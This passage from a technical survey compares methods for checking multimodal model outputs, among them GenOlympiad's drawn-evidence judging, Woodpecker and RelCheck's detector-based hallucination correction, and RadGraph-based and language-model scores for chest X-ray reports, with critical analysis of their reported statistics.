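| Qwen3-VL | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

With Qwen3-VL, GM reaches 94.5%, against 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. This comparison somewhat favours Soft-TIFA, because its questions come from the same templates as the prompts and the human verdicts were also built up atom by atom. On Winoground and GenAI-Bench, where neither condition holds, Ramos and colleagues found that VQAScore did better than Soft-TIFA. VQAScore also did slightly better in the first comparison with GPT-4o, the VQA model that *LogicVal* (2026) used for its Soft-TIFA baseline.

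Soft-TIFA is still weak at judging relations between animals. For verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", people gave Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average of 65.0%, while Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4%. A low score on a verb may therefore be due more to the VQA model's errors than to errors in the image.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether Soft-TIFA is less prone to drift by running it and VQAScore on three VQA models released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore's AUROC was high for generators older than the VQA model and fell for newer ones, while Soft-TIFA's fell less. They suggest that a change in how images look may matter less when each question is simple, but accept that Soft-TIFA could drift in the same way over a longer period. Another possible explanation is that newer generators make fewer mistakes per image, and a single question about the whole prompt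 is more likely to miss the problem when one atom is wrong than when five are. VQAScore could then get worse on newer generators even if the style of the images hadn't changed.

### Drawing the evidence

GenEval's boxes let a person see why an image failed, but its detector recognizes only 80 kinds of object. VQA models can answer questions about almost anything, but they don't show their evidence. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) combines the advantages of both by having a multimodal model mark its evidence on the image before a program decides whether the image passes.

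GenOlympiad has 801 prompts that are hard to satisfy but possible to check, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131, or one for a compass needle that points toward the setting sun. Each prompt has its own evaluation program, which Claude Opus 5 wrote from human instructions. The program starts with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice. An image that fails any of these scores zero, a rule similar to DSG's for parent questions. For 557 of the prompts, the hard questions require evidence drawn on the image.

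For the dice, the program draws a box around each die that the judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) locates. The judge checks the boxes on the marked image, and the process repeats until the judge accepts them or the attempts run out. The judge then reads the number on each die, and ordinary code counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. For the compass, the program extends a line from the needle and outlines the sun. Once the judge confirms that the line lies on the needle, code checks whether the line crosses the sun's outline.

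The judge never does the arithmetic, and the step that proposes boxes doesn't receive the expected count. This removes a source of error, since a model given a prompt for 23 dice might well propose 23 boxes even if the image shows a different number.

To test the method, Hu and colleagues had 41 people answer questions about images from five generators, with three people per question. On 117 hard questions that required drawn evidence, the judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly (80 of 117) and 91.5% with the full procedure (107 of 117). The gain is too large to be chance, but it can't be attributed to drawing alone, because the full procedure also splits the question into parts, allows repeated attempts and uses code for the arithmetic. Hu and colleagues didn't test these steps separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

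Their results also give the rates r and f. Across all 365 questions, including the easy ones, the evaluator passed 174 of the 187 that people passed and 4 of the 178 that people failed. That makes r about 0.93 and f about 0.02, so a pass multiplies the odds that the image is right on that point by about 41. A fail lowers an 80% probability that it is right to about 22%. Both verdicts are much stronger evidence than a lookup in a typical generated scene graph.

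These figures have two limits. The same programs scored the human answers and the judge's, so if Claude wrote a program that tests the wrong thing, the human and automatic verdicts would both be wrong and still count as agreement. The comparison also leaves out questions on which the evaluator reached no verdict.

### Tasks without a verdict

If the judge can't confirm the evidence within the allowed attempts, GenOlympiad withholds the task and leaves it out of the generator's score. This can happen when objects are tiny, overlap heavily or blend into the background, when lettering is unreadable, or when the image contains different objects from those specified in the program. Withholding the task treats a failed lookup as unknown, in line with the open-world reading. It also avoids a problem with GenEval, where a good picture can fail because the detector didn't recognise a toothbrush.

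But the withheld tasks are not a random sample. Across 25 systems, the rank correlation between the share of tasks withheld because of failed grounding and the strict score, which requires every hard question to be right, was −0.92. The weaker generators thus had more of their images left out. If w is the share withheld, s the score on the remaining tasks, and u the share of withheld images that are actually right, the score on all tasks would be

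S = (1 − w) × s + w × u

Suppose a strong generator scores 24% with 5% of its tasks withheld, and a weak one scores 10% with 30% withheld. If all the withheld images are wrong, the true scores are 22.8% and 7%, so the weak generator's published score is three points too high. If all the withheld images are right, the true scores are 27.8% and 37%, and the weak generator ranks higher.

The first case is probably closer to the truth, because unreadable lettering and unexpected objects are usually real faults. Some withheld images could still be right, such as a correct pile of 35 overlapping objects that the judge can't separate. People could settle this by checking a sample of the withheld images. Without that check, a score is easier to interpret if it is reported with the share of images withheld and the two extremes given by u = 0 and u = 1.

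Withholding could also cause trouble if someone used the score to train a generator. An image that the judge can't read doesn't lower the score, but a readable mistake does, so training might reward clutter.

The other drawback is that the judge reads each image 59.5 times on average, counting all the questions and confirmations, which comes to nearly 48,000 reads for one generator on the full set. Some of these reads are unnecessary for simpler checks. On easy questions, one direct answer agreed with people 94.7% of the time, and taking the majority of three answers raised this only to 95.3%. The extra reads are most worthwhile for counts, angles and exact positions, where direct answers are much less reliable.

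## Woodpecker and RelCheck: correcting an answer with detected boxes and relations

The checks described so far produce a score or a verdict. A program can also use the same kinds of evidence to correct what a multimodal model has written about an image. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, using a combination of existing models without training any of them. The system needs only the image and the text, so it can correct the output of any multimodal model.

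### Woodpecker's five steps

Suppose a model describes the photograph of the woman beside the parked bicycle as "a woman in a red coat rides a bicycle". Woodpecker would handle the sentence like this:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the main objects: woman, coat and bicycle.
2. GPT-3.5 writes questions about them, such as "What color is the coat?" and "What is the woman doing?" A template adds a question about whether each object is there and how many there are.
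3. The detector Grounding DINO answers the questions about existence and number, and the VQA model BLIP-2 answers the rest.
4. Another model turns each question and its answer into a claim, such as "The woman is standing."
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the sentence to fit the claims, with as few changes as possible, and adds the coordinates of each object's box so that a reader can check it.

Unlike GenEval's detector, the one described in *Grounding DINO* (2023) is open-set, which means that it looks for whatever objects a text names.

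The instructions for the second step limit what Woodpecker can catch. They favor questions about a single entity, so GPT-3.5 may never generate one about whether the woman is on the bicycle. The correction then depends on BLIP-2's answer to a question about what she is doing. GPT-3.5 must also skip anything qualified with "maybe" or "likely" in the description.

### POPE and MME

Researchers usually test such corrections on two sets of yes-or-no questions. The questions in one set, POPE, take the form "Is there a [object] in the image?" They are about COCO photographs, and half of the objects are present. POPE has three versions, which draw the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest for a model that predicts objects from context.

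POPE's labels are not very reliable. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. Another 13.8% of the "yes" labels were debatable. In one case, parsley had been labeled as broccoli. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 fell to tenth.

*MME* (2023) is a broader benchmark, and work on hallucination mostly uses four of its subtasks: existence, count, position and colour. Each has 30 images with two questions per image, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". The score for a subtask is

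score = 100 × (share of questions right + share of images with both questions right)

The maximum score is 200 per subtask and 800 in total. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50 on each subtask, and one that answers at random scores 75 on average.

Woodpecker raised the total score of LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, from 421.7 to 565.0. Nearly all of the gain came from counting (95.0 to 160.0) and colour (78.3 to 155.0). The position score barely changed, from 53.3 to 55.0. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is weak at judging positions, and that GPT-3.5 may not have been able to work them out from the box coordinates.

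On POPE with randomly drawn objects, four models had accuracies between 54.7% and 86.0% before correction and between 85.3% and 87.7% after it, so it hardly mattered which model had written the original answer. Yin and colleagues also corrected the answers of a dummy model that always says "yes", and 79.2% of its corrected answers on MME were right. On tests like these, a corrected score therefore mostly reflects how well the detector and the VQA model can answer the questions on their own.

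### What RelCheck adds

Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, keep Woodpecker's first four steps, with newer models, and add two kinds of evidence about relations. One is a list of triples from RelTR, the scene graph generator trained on Visual Genome. The other is a set of positions that a program computes from Grounding DINO's boxes. Let x and y be the coordinates of a box's centre, measured from the top left corner as fractions of the image's width and height. The rules for boxes B₁ and B₂ are

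left-of(B₁, B₂): x₁ < x₂ − T

above(B₁, B₂): y₁ < y₂ − T

on/inside(B₁, B₂): B₁ lies within B₂, with a tolerance of 5%

T is 0.08, so two centres less than 8% of the image's width apart count as neither left nor right of each other. This margin is fixed, whereas GenEval's grows with the size of the boxes, so the program may not record which of two small cups standing side by side is on the left. The rule for "on" and "inside" is even cruder. It places a woman standing in front of a bus on or in the bus, because her box lies within the bus's box.

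The rules work well for left and right. For one MME image, LLaVA answered yes, the car was on the left side of the fire hydrant. Grounding DINO found both objects. The centre of the car's box was to the right of the centre of the hydrant's box by more than the margin, so the program recorded (car, right of, fire hydrant). The corrector changed "left" to "right", which turned the answer from "yes" to "no". The Woodpecker-style baseline had no evidence about the relation and did not correct the mistake.

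A second published example is less convincing. LLaVA described people sitting at a pavement café as "walking down the street", and RelTR produced (people, sitting, sidewalk). The VQA model had also answered that the people were sitting outside at a café, and the corrector cited that answer as its evidence, yet Patil and colleagues present this as an error that the detector and the VQA model would have missed.

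GPT-5.4 corrects the answer, using instructions that rank the evidence. Object counts from Grounding DINO come first, provided there are only a few objects. Next come the VQA model's answers, RelTR's triples, and the positions computed from boxes, in that order. The instructions warn that RelTR's list may be incomplete, so a missing triple is not evidence against a claim. They also tell GPT-5.4 to ignore the computed positions for "in front of" and "behind", because flat boxes don't show depth.

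GPT-5.4 has to name the evidence for each edit. A program then measures the Levenshtein distance between the old and new text, which is the smallest number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If the distance is below 3 or above 50, the program keeps the original text. The upper limit is meant to stop GPT-5.4 from rewriting the whole answer and adding new mistakes. Changing "left" to "right" takes four steps and passes. But changing "on" to "in" takes one and "man" to "woman" takes two, so the program would reject either correction if it were the only one. It would also reject the deletion of an invented sentence longer than 50 characters.

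### The results

Patil and colleagues corrected the output of the first version of LLaVA (13 billion parameters). Their baseline is a rebuilt version of Woodpecker in which GPT-5.4-mini answers the questions about attributes and rewrites the text.

| MME subtask | Uncorrected | Woodpecker-style baseline | RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 130.0 | 185.0 | 195.0 |
| Count | 58.3 | 146.7 | 146.7 |
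| Position | 50.0 | 103.3 | 135.0 |
| Colour | 55.0 | 150.0 | 153.3 |
| Total | 293.3 | 585.0 | 630.0 |

The uncorrected model got exactly half of the position questions right and never both for the same image. It must therefore have given the same answer to both questions for all 30 images, so its answers contained no information about position. Every point above 50 in that row comes from the other models in the pipeline.

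On POPE, RelCheck's accuracy was 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than the baseline's. That is three to seven questions out of 500, far less than the share of wrong labels. The drop in recall, the share of objects labelled as present for which the answer was "yes", is more informative. It fell from 98.2% for uncorrected LLaVA to 79.6% after RelCheck's correction. The pipeline treats any object that Grounding DINO doesn't find as absent. This closed-world reading turned many correct answers into wrong ones, though some of those objects may have been mislabelled. The correction still improved accuracy overall because uncorrected LLaVA also answered "yes" for most of the absent objects.

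Patil and colleagues added the parts one at a time to find out where the gain on position came from. Replacing the baseline's corrector with GPT-5.4 raised the position score by 1.7 points, the computed positions added 16.7, and RelTR's triples added another 13.3.

The 16.7 points are plausible, because the rules produced evidence for 52 of the 60 position questions. RelTR's contribution is harder to explain, because MME's position questions are all about left and right, and none of the spatial predicates that Patil and colleagues list for RelTR ("on", "next to" and "under") distinguishes the two. They also credit RelTR with the gain on existence, but that score had already reached 195 before they added its triples.

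Another result suggests that the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the added evidence. Adding the computed positions raised the total by 38.3 points, of which 21.7 came from existence and colour, but the rules produced evidence for only five of those 120 questions. All five would have had to change from wrong to right to account for the 21.7 points. Some of that gain is more likely to be ordinary variation in GPT-5.4's output, and a similar amount of variation could produce the 13.3 points credited to RelTR.

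### Seven more right answers

RelCheck answered 200 of the four subtasks' 240 questions correctly, only seven more than the baseline. Its lead in the score is 45 points because MME gives extra credit when both questions about an image are answered correctly. On the position subtask, RelCheck had five more correct answers than the baseline and seven more images with both answers correct.

The two systems disagreed on 35 questions, of which RelCheck got 21 right and the baseline 14. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time (p = 0.31 in an exact two-sided test). On position alone, the split was 13 to 8 (p = 0.38). These results are compatible with no real difference between the systems.

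Patil and colleagues report p = 0.025 for a comparison between RelCheck and a version of itself that has GPT-5.4 as the corrector but no evidence about relations. That version scored 580.0. The result supports the claim that the added evidence helps GPT-5.4, but not that RelCheck beats the Woodpecker-style baseline.

A test that counted images instead of questions might favour RelCheck more, since the number of images with both position answers right rose from 11 to 18 out of 30. If all of the original 11 stayed right, p would be about 0.02, but Patil and colleagues don't report how many did. A larger set of questions would settle the matter. Repeated runs would also help, and *Mask What Matters* (2026) averages three runs on these subtasks because they are so small.

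In the eight position questions that RelCheck lost, the computed position was correct, but GPT-5.4 didn't use it because other evidence conflicted with it. Ranking computed positions last may have contributed to this. They should probably be ranked first for left and right.

### The missing comparison

RelCheck uses far stronger models to correct a model from 2023. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, already answers questions about attributes from the image. Patil and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.4 on answering the MME questions directly from the image, so it's unclear whether the boxes and triples improve on asking the stronger model alone.

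Other published scores give some reason for doubt. The original *MME* leaderboard gives GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model from 2023, 160 on counting, compared with RelCheck's 146.7. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) reports uncorrected scores totalling 631 for LLaVA-1.5, the successor to the model that RelCheck corrects. That is about the same as RelCheck's total. Such scores depend heavily on the set-up, though, and *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026) gives LLaVA-1.5 only 514. *RVSD* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raised LLaVA-1.5's total to 651.7 without an outside checker, by changing which parts of the image the model draws on as it writes.

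RelCheck's position rules also have gaps that don't show in the MME score. They need a box for each object, so if Grounding DINO misses the hydrant, RelCheck won't catch a false claim about where the car is relative to it. The rules also can't check claims about depth, which MME's position questions don't test. Patil and colleagues suggest adding a model that estimates depth from a single image.

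### Two checks without a scene graph

*Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents VBackChecker, a single multimodal model with 7 billion parameters that checks a description without splitting it into claims. The model tries to outline whatever the description refers to. If it can, it accepts the description and produces the outline. Otherwise it rejects the description and outputs an explanation of what is wrong, for example that the tree is on the left, not the right.

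Guo and colleagues trained the model on 300,000 correct descriptions, 100,000 of which came with outlines, and 500,000 false ones. Qwen2-VL produced most of the false ones by inserting errors into correct descriptions. Learning to draw outlines seems to help the model judge text, since its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 57.3% without that part of the training.

The test behind these figures has 3,000 descriptions written by 18 multimodal models, and three people checked each one. About half contain a hallucination, so guessing gives roughly 50%. GPT-4o got 63.9% when it gave only a verdict and 68.3% when it also explained its decision. VBackChecker thus comes close to a much larger model, but neither is reliable:

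| Checker | True descriptions accepted | False descriptions rejected | An 80% probability after acceptance | An 80% probability after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBackChecker | 60.9% | 64.1% | 87% | 71% |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 81.6% | 53.8% | 88% | 58% |

The last two columns use Bayes' rule, assuming a description has an 80% chance of being true before it is checked. A rejection by VBackChecker is weak evidence that a description is false, because VBackChecker also rejects 39% of true descriptions. However, it catches 64.9% of relation errors, compared with 39.2% for GPT-4o.

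Guo and colleagues also report accuracies of 99.3%, 93.2% and 70.3% for VBackChecker on the three versions of POPE, but these can't be standard POPE scores. A model that rejected almost everything in the main test scored 99.2%, 89.1% and 34.9% on POPE, and one that accepted almost everything scored 0.5%, 10.8% and 64.9%. Nearly all the statements in the random version were apparently false, so rejecting them all would have been about as accurate as using VBackChecker.

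The outlines are also less useful as evidence for relations than for objects. An outline of "the woman riding a bicycle" may look just like an outline of the woman standing next to the bicycle. The outline shows which woman the model meant, but not why the model concluded that she was riding.

*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, CVPR 2026) makes more specific corrections. It trains a multimodal model with 72 billion parameters to list the wrong words in a description and sort them into six types: object, attribute, number, relation, written text and named entity. Ordinary code then marks those words, and a second model decides whether each one needs correcting and suggests a replacement. Code copies the rest of the text, so the model can't accidentally change it.

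ZINA uses a graph only to make training data. A language model inserts errors into correct descriptions and records in the graph which errors depend on others. For example, if it invents some apples, a false statement about their location depends on that error. A program then removes errors at random, along with any that depend on them, producing many different combinations of errors.

On 400 descriptions in which people had marked the errors, ZINA's F1 score for finding them was 45.2, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o. Wada and colleagues acknowledge that ZINA still misses many. ZINA also receives a human-written caption of the image, averaging 144 words. GPT-4o scored 27.0 with the caption but not the image, only 2.4 points less than with both, so for GPT-4o at least, the task is mostly a comparison of two texts. Wada and colleagues don't report how well ZINA does without the caption.

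ZINA is also weak on relations. The supplement to *ZINA* compares it with HalLocalizer, the detector from *HalLoc*, on *HalLoc*'s own data. ZINA did better on objects, attributes and scenes but worse on relations, with an F1 score of 0.64 against HalLocalizer's 0.71.

Relation errors also make up only 14.8% of the hallucinations in Guo and colleagues' test and 8.2% of the errors that people marked in GPT-4o's descriptions for ZINA. Even a perfect check on relations would leave most of the mistakes in such descriptions uncorrected.

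## RadGraph: checking chest X-ray reports

A wrong relation is often more serious in a chest X-ray report than in a description of an ordinary photograph, because writing "right" for "left" can send a doctor to the wrong lung. X-ray reports use a narrow vocabulary, which makes them easier to turn into graphs than most captions. Researchers who train multimodal models to draft X-ray reports often check the drafts with a parser called RadGraph.

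### Marking what is absent

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, divide the clinically relevant words of a report into anatomy and observations. Anatomy covers body parts, such as "lung". Observations cover what the radiologist sees or infers, such as "effusion" (a build-up of fluid) or "increased". Each observation has one of three labels: definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect these entities:

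- "Located at" links an observation to a body part.
- "Modify" links a describing word to the observation or body part it describes.
- "Suggestive of" links two observations when the radiologist infers the second from the first, as when an opacity suggests pneumonia.

Take the sentence "Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax". The patient has a little fluid around the left lung, but no air between the lung and the chest wall, which could make the lung collapse. The graph has five entities and three relations:

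```
small --modify--> effusion --located at--> pleural <--modify-- left
(present)         (present)                (anatomy)           (anatomy)

pneumothorax
(absent)
```

The word "no" isn't an entity. It determines the label on "pneumothorax".

An ordinary scene graph can't express "no pneumothorax", because it lists only what is present. RadGraph can also label an observation as absent. If a report rules out a pneumothorax and doesn't mention a rib fracture, a check against RadGraph's labels can show that a model's claim of a pneumothorax contradicts the report, while its claim of a rib fracture just doesn't appear there. Radiologists often rule things out, and when Jain and colleagues ran their parser on 220,763 reports, it labelled 23% of the observations as absent.

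When a report doesn't mention an abnormality, the omission is still ambiguous. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) point out that some radiologists list every abnormality they have ruled out, while others write short reports and expect readers to assume that anything unmentioned is absent. The closed-world reading therefore suits some radiologists' reports better than others.

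To train the parser, radiologists annotated 500 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Two radiologists then separately annotated 100 test reports, half from Boston and half from Stanford. The table gives F1 scores:

| | Entities, Boston | Entities, Stanford | Relations, Boston | Relations, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser against radiologists | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
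| One radiologist against the other | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The parser does worse on relations in the Stanford reports, but the radiologists also agree less with each other there, and the parser comes close to their level of agreement. The drop therefore seems to come more from reports that are hard to annotate than from a parser that fails outside Boston. For example, "right greater than left pleural effusions" has no single correct graph under the annotation scheme. The parser is weakest on hedged statements. On the Boston reports, its F1 was 0.70 for uncertain observations and 0.95 for absent ones.

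### The cost of one wrong word

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), who released the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, turned these graphs into a score called RadGraph F1. A program parses the generated report and the radiologist's report, calculates F1 for entities and for relations, and averages the two scores. Entities match if they have the same words and label, and relations match if they have the same type and both of their entities are the same.

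Suppose a model writes "Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" when the radiologist wrote "left":

entities: 4 of 5 match, F1 = 0.80

relations: 2 of 3 match, F1 = 0.67

RadGraph F1 = (0.80 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.73

If the model gets the side right but reports a pneumothorax that the radiologist ruled out, four of five entities still match, all three relations match, and the score is 0.90. A pneumothorax can be an emergency, but inventing one lowers the score less than swapping the sides does, because "pneumothorax" has no relations in this graph. In a longer report, either error would lower the score even less.

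Harmless differences in wording can lower RadGraph F1 more. Banerjee and colleagues took 240 reports from hospitals in six countries and had GPT-4 rewrite them in a single style, then insert errors. The flawed reports had an average RadGraph F1 of about 0.68 when compared with the rewritten originals, but only about 0.42 when compared with the radiologists' own wording. Writing "within the acceptable range" instead of "normal" is enough to produce mismatched entities.

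One of the flawed reports scored 0.62 with five errors, and another scored 0.35 with only one. Banerjee and colleagues present these as failures of the score, but the 0.35 seems fair because that report's one error was to list signs of pneumonia that the radiologist had ruled out. Counting errors is also a flawed measure if it ignores how serious they are.

Published systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49, according to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*. The paper argues that the parser's mistakes keep even a perfectly faithful report well below 1. But however bad the parser is, it would make the same mistakes on a word-for-word copy, which would still score 1, so they can't be the main reason. Differences in wording, and in what each report includes, probably matter more.

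### Errors counted by radiologists

To find out which automatic scores track real errors, Yu and colleagues had six radiologists compare 200 candidate reports with the original reports for 50 X-ray studies. The radiologists counted false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severities, and comparisons with earlier scans that were unsupported or missing. They also judged whether each error was clinically significant.

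The candidates were real reports on other patients, not model drafts. Yu and colleagues picked each one because it came closest to the original on one of four automatic scores. This made the errors easier to identify, but model drafts may contain different ones.

In the first analysis, RadGraph F1 had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of errors. BLEU, which only compares word sequences, did equally well, and BERTScore, which compares texts using vectors from a language model, reached 0.50. A later review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, ranks RadGraph F1 as the best single score and RadCliQ, a combination of four scores, as the best overall. The single scores were evidently so close that their order depended on the details of the analysis.

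Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, replaced graph matching with a language model that reads both reports, lists the findings they share, and counts errors of the same six types:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

For the report with the wrong side, the model should count one match (no pneumothorax) and one significant error, which gives a score of 0.5. The report with the invented pneumothorax would also score 0.5. On the ReXVal data, GREEN correlated with the total number of errors at 0.63, compared with 0.47 for RadGraph F1. The radiologists' counts correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.64, so there was little room for improvement on this test.

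GREEN gives every significant error the same weight. *CRIMSON* (2026) weights errors by severity. In a 30-case test published with it, its rankings of reports matched those of radiologists in every case.

RadFact, which Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MAIRA-2*, works sentence by sentence. It uses the language model Llama 3 to check whether each generated sentence follows from the radiologist's report, which gives precision, and whether each of the radiologist's sentences follows from the generated report, which gives recall. A partly correct sentence counts as wrong, for example one that correctly reports a pneumothorax but not that it has improved.

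*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores on pairs of ReXVal reports for the same X-ray. The table shows how often each score ranked the report in which radiologists had counted fewer errors as the better one, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |
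| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |

RadGraph F1 was no better than chance at identifying which report left out more. This is a serious weakness because models leave out a lot. In an exploratory review in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), clinicians found major findings missing in 15 of 22 cases.

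Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists count the errors in 100 model-generated reports. On false findings, CRIMSON's ranking matched each radiologist's about 76% of the time, while RadGraph F1's matched one radiologist's 43% of the time and the other's 58%. On omissions, no score's ranking matched either radiologist's more than about 64% of the time, and none was clearly better than chance at matching the second radiologist's. Even the two radiologists' rankings matched each other only 63% to 66% of the time.

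Other recent tests also favour language models over graph matching. *RadEval* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between RadGraph F1 and the number of significant errors when it pooled all its reports, and judged GREEN the most reliable single score. Across the six hospitals that Banerjee and colleagues studied, RadGraph F1's correlation with expert error counts ranged from −0.27 to 0.21. With 40 reports per hospital, none of these values clearly differs from zero. On the same reports, the correlation for a line-by-line comparison by GPT-4 ranged from 0.34 to 0.60.

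GREEN has since been outperformed too, by a newer score called RadMatch. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), RadMatch had a correlation of 0.49 with significant errors on one set of reports, compared with 0.35 for GREEN. RadGraph is still used, though. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses it both to evaluate a model and as a reward in training.

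### Two reports and no X-ray

RadGraph F1 compares one report with another and never uses the X-ray, although *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) calls it the current standard for evaluating "clinical grounding". GREEN, CRIMSON and RadFact's text scores also compare reports without using the X-ray. The radiologists for ReXVal counted errors relative to the original report too, so agreement with their counts can't show that a score detects errors about the image.

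Suppose the radiologist overlooked a rib fracture. If the model overlooks it too, the reports match and RadGraph F1 is 1. If the model correctly reports it, the generated graph gains two entities (rib and fracture) and one relation that the reference lacks. Entity F1 falls to 0.83, relation F1 to 0.86, and RadGraph F1 to 0.85, a larger drop than if the model had invented a pneumothorax.

A radiologist may also leave something out on purpose. Reports tend to address the question the referring doctor asked, and a follow-up report may contain little more than "no change". The graph of such a report lacks findings still plainly visible on the X-ray.

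Bannur and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Their model, MAIRA-2, drafts chest X-ray reports. On GR-Bench, a set of reports from US hospitals, it scored above 70% on both RadFact precision and recall. A thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 of the drafts found that 123 of 135 sentences (91%) needed no change. The review was small, and RadFact is strict about partly correct sentences, but some of the gap between the two results probably comes from true sentences that the original report doesn't support. The review also confirmed that omissions are the main problem, since they made up 15 of the 25 errors.

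### Tying findings to the image

In *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021) built scene graphs modeled on Visual Genome for 242,072 chest X-rays. One program draws boxes around up to 29 anatomical locations, such as the left lung. Another extracts findings from the radiologist's report and attaches them to these locations. The graph can also record that a finding is absent, as in (right lung, has no, lung opacity).

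Wu and colleagues checked the extracted links between findings and locations on 500 reports and measured precision and recall of 0.94. These figures may be slightly too high, because the annotators corrected the program's output instead of starting from scratch. Most of the false links put the finding on the wrong side. The program reads one sentence at a time, and "left" or "right" is often in a different sentence from the finding.

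The boxes make claims easier to check, but they mark anatomy rather than findings. If a model reports a small nodule in the left lung, a doctor can use the graph to locate the left lung but not the nodule. The findings also come entirely from the report, so a fracture the radiologist missed won't be in the graph.

MAIRA-2 writes one finding per sentence and adds the coordinates of one or more boxes if the finding has a definite location, so "No pneumothorax" gets no box. To score the boxes for each sentence that the radiologist's report supports, RadFact checks whether at least half of the area the model marked lies inside the boxes that people drew for the matching findings.

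By this test, the boxes were right for 68.8% of the supported sentences with boxes on GR-Bench and 80.2% on a second dataset, PadChest-GR. Of all sentences with boxes, only 33.5% on GR-Bench and 37.1% on PadChest-GR had both supported text and correct boxes. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first shows that the text was supported in about half of the sentences with boxes. That is well below MAIRA-2's precision for all sentences on GR-Bench, probably because the sentences without boxes include many easy ones saying that something is normal or absent.

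So a doctor can't treat a box as proof of a finding, or use boxes to spot a finding the model left out.

RadRef, the score that Schwartz and colleagues developed, does address omissions, and it doesn't need a radiologist's report. A medical multimodal model looks at the X-ray and answers two opposite questions about each of 69 findings: whether it is present, and whether the chest is free of it. If p and a are the probabilities of "yes" to these questions, the estimated probability of the finding is

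I = (p + 1 − a) / 2

A model that tends to say "yes" to everything thus ends up near 0.5 instead of making a confident mistake. Five free descriptions of the X-ray by another model can raise the estimate. A language model then sorts the findings into those that the draft asserts, denies or doesn't mention, and each finding earns

asserted: I − 0.75

denied: 0.25 − I

not mentioned: 0

If I = 0.95 for an effusion, asserting it adds 0.20 to the total and denying it subtracts 0.70. Leaving it out adds nothing, but the 0.20 still counts toward the maximum score, which the program divides the total by. The program also gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the scan and to those with a confident estimate.

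On the ReXVal pairs, RadRef agreed with the radiologists 70.2% of the time on omissions and 73.1% overall, about the same as GREEN. However, its scores tied on 38% of the pairs. Counting each tie as half right lowers the overall figure to 64.3%.

RadRef also ignores the side, severity and change over time of a finding, so it would score "small right pleural effusion" the same as "small left pleural effusion". RadGraph F1 at least penalises that error. RadRef's estimates also come from models that may overlook the same faint fracture as the model that wrote the draft, in which case the omission would again not lower the score.

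### Comparisons with earlier scans

Radiologists often describe change, as in "the effusion has decreased", which nobody can check against a single X-ray. In RadGraph, "decreased" is another observation that modifies "effusion", so the graph doesn't show which earlier scan the radiologist meant. *RadGraph2* (2023) extends the scheme to disease progression, but it still works from the text alone.

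Models learn to write such comparisons even when they have no earlier scan to compare. Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without earlier scans or the part of the report that refers to them. This version still mentioned changes at close to the dataset's background rate of 75%. The full model, which had learned to use earlier scans, made far fewer of these claims when it didn't receive one.

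A check against the radiologist's report may even reward such inventions. Among test patients with an earlier scan, 92% of the radiologists' reports contained a comparison. A model that guesses "unchanged" without seeing an earlier scan will sometimes match the radiologist's report, and RadGraph F1 would then count the guess as correct.

A proper check needs both X-rays. Chest ImaGenome provides a starting point because it links the same anatomical location in consecutive scans and records whether the radiologist described it as improved, worsened or unchanged. Extracting these links is harder than extracting findings from a single report. Precision was 0.83 and recall 0.76 when both the finding and the change had to be correct. Wu and colleagues then trained a simple model to compare two scans and predict whether signs of excess fluid in a lung had improved or worsened. Its predictions matched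 the radiologists' reports 75.3% of the time.

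## Compositional Chain-of-Thought and Scene Graph Thinking: models that write the graph themselves

A multimodal model can also write a scene graph itself and then use it to answer a question about the image. This requires no annotators or separate generator, and it gives the reader a list of items to check against the image. But the graph helps to check the answer only if the graph is accurate and the answer depends on it. A model that misreads an image may make the same mistake in both the graph and the answer.

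### A graph before the answer

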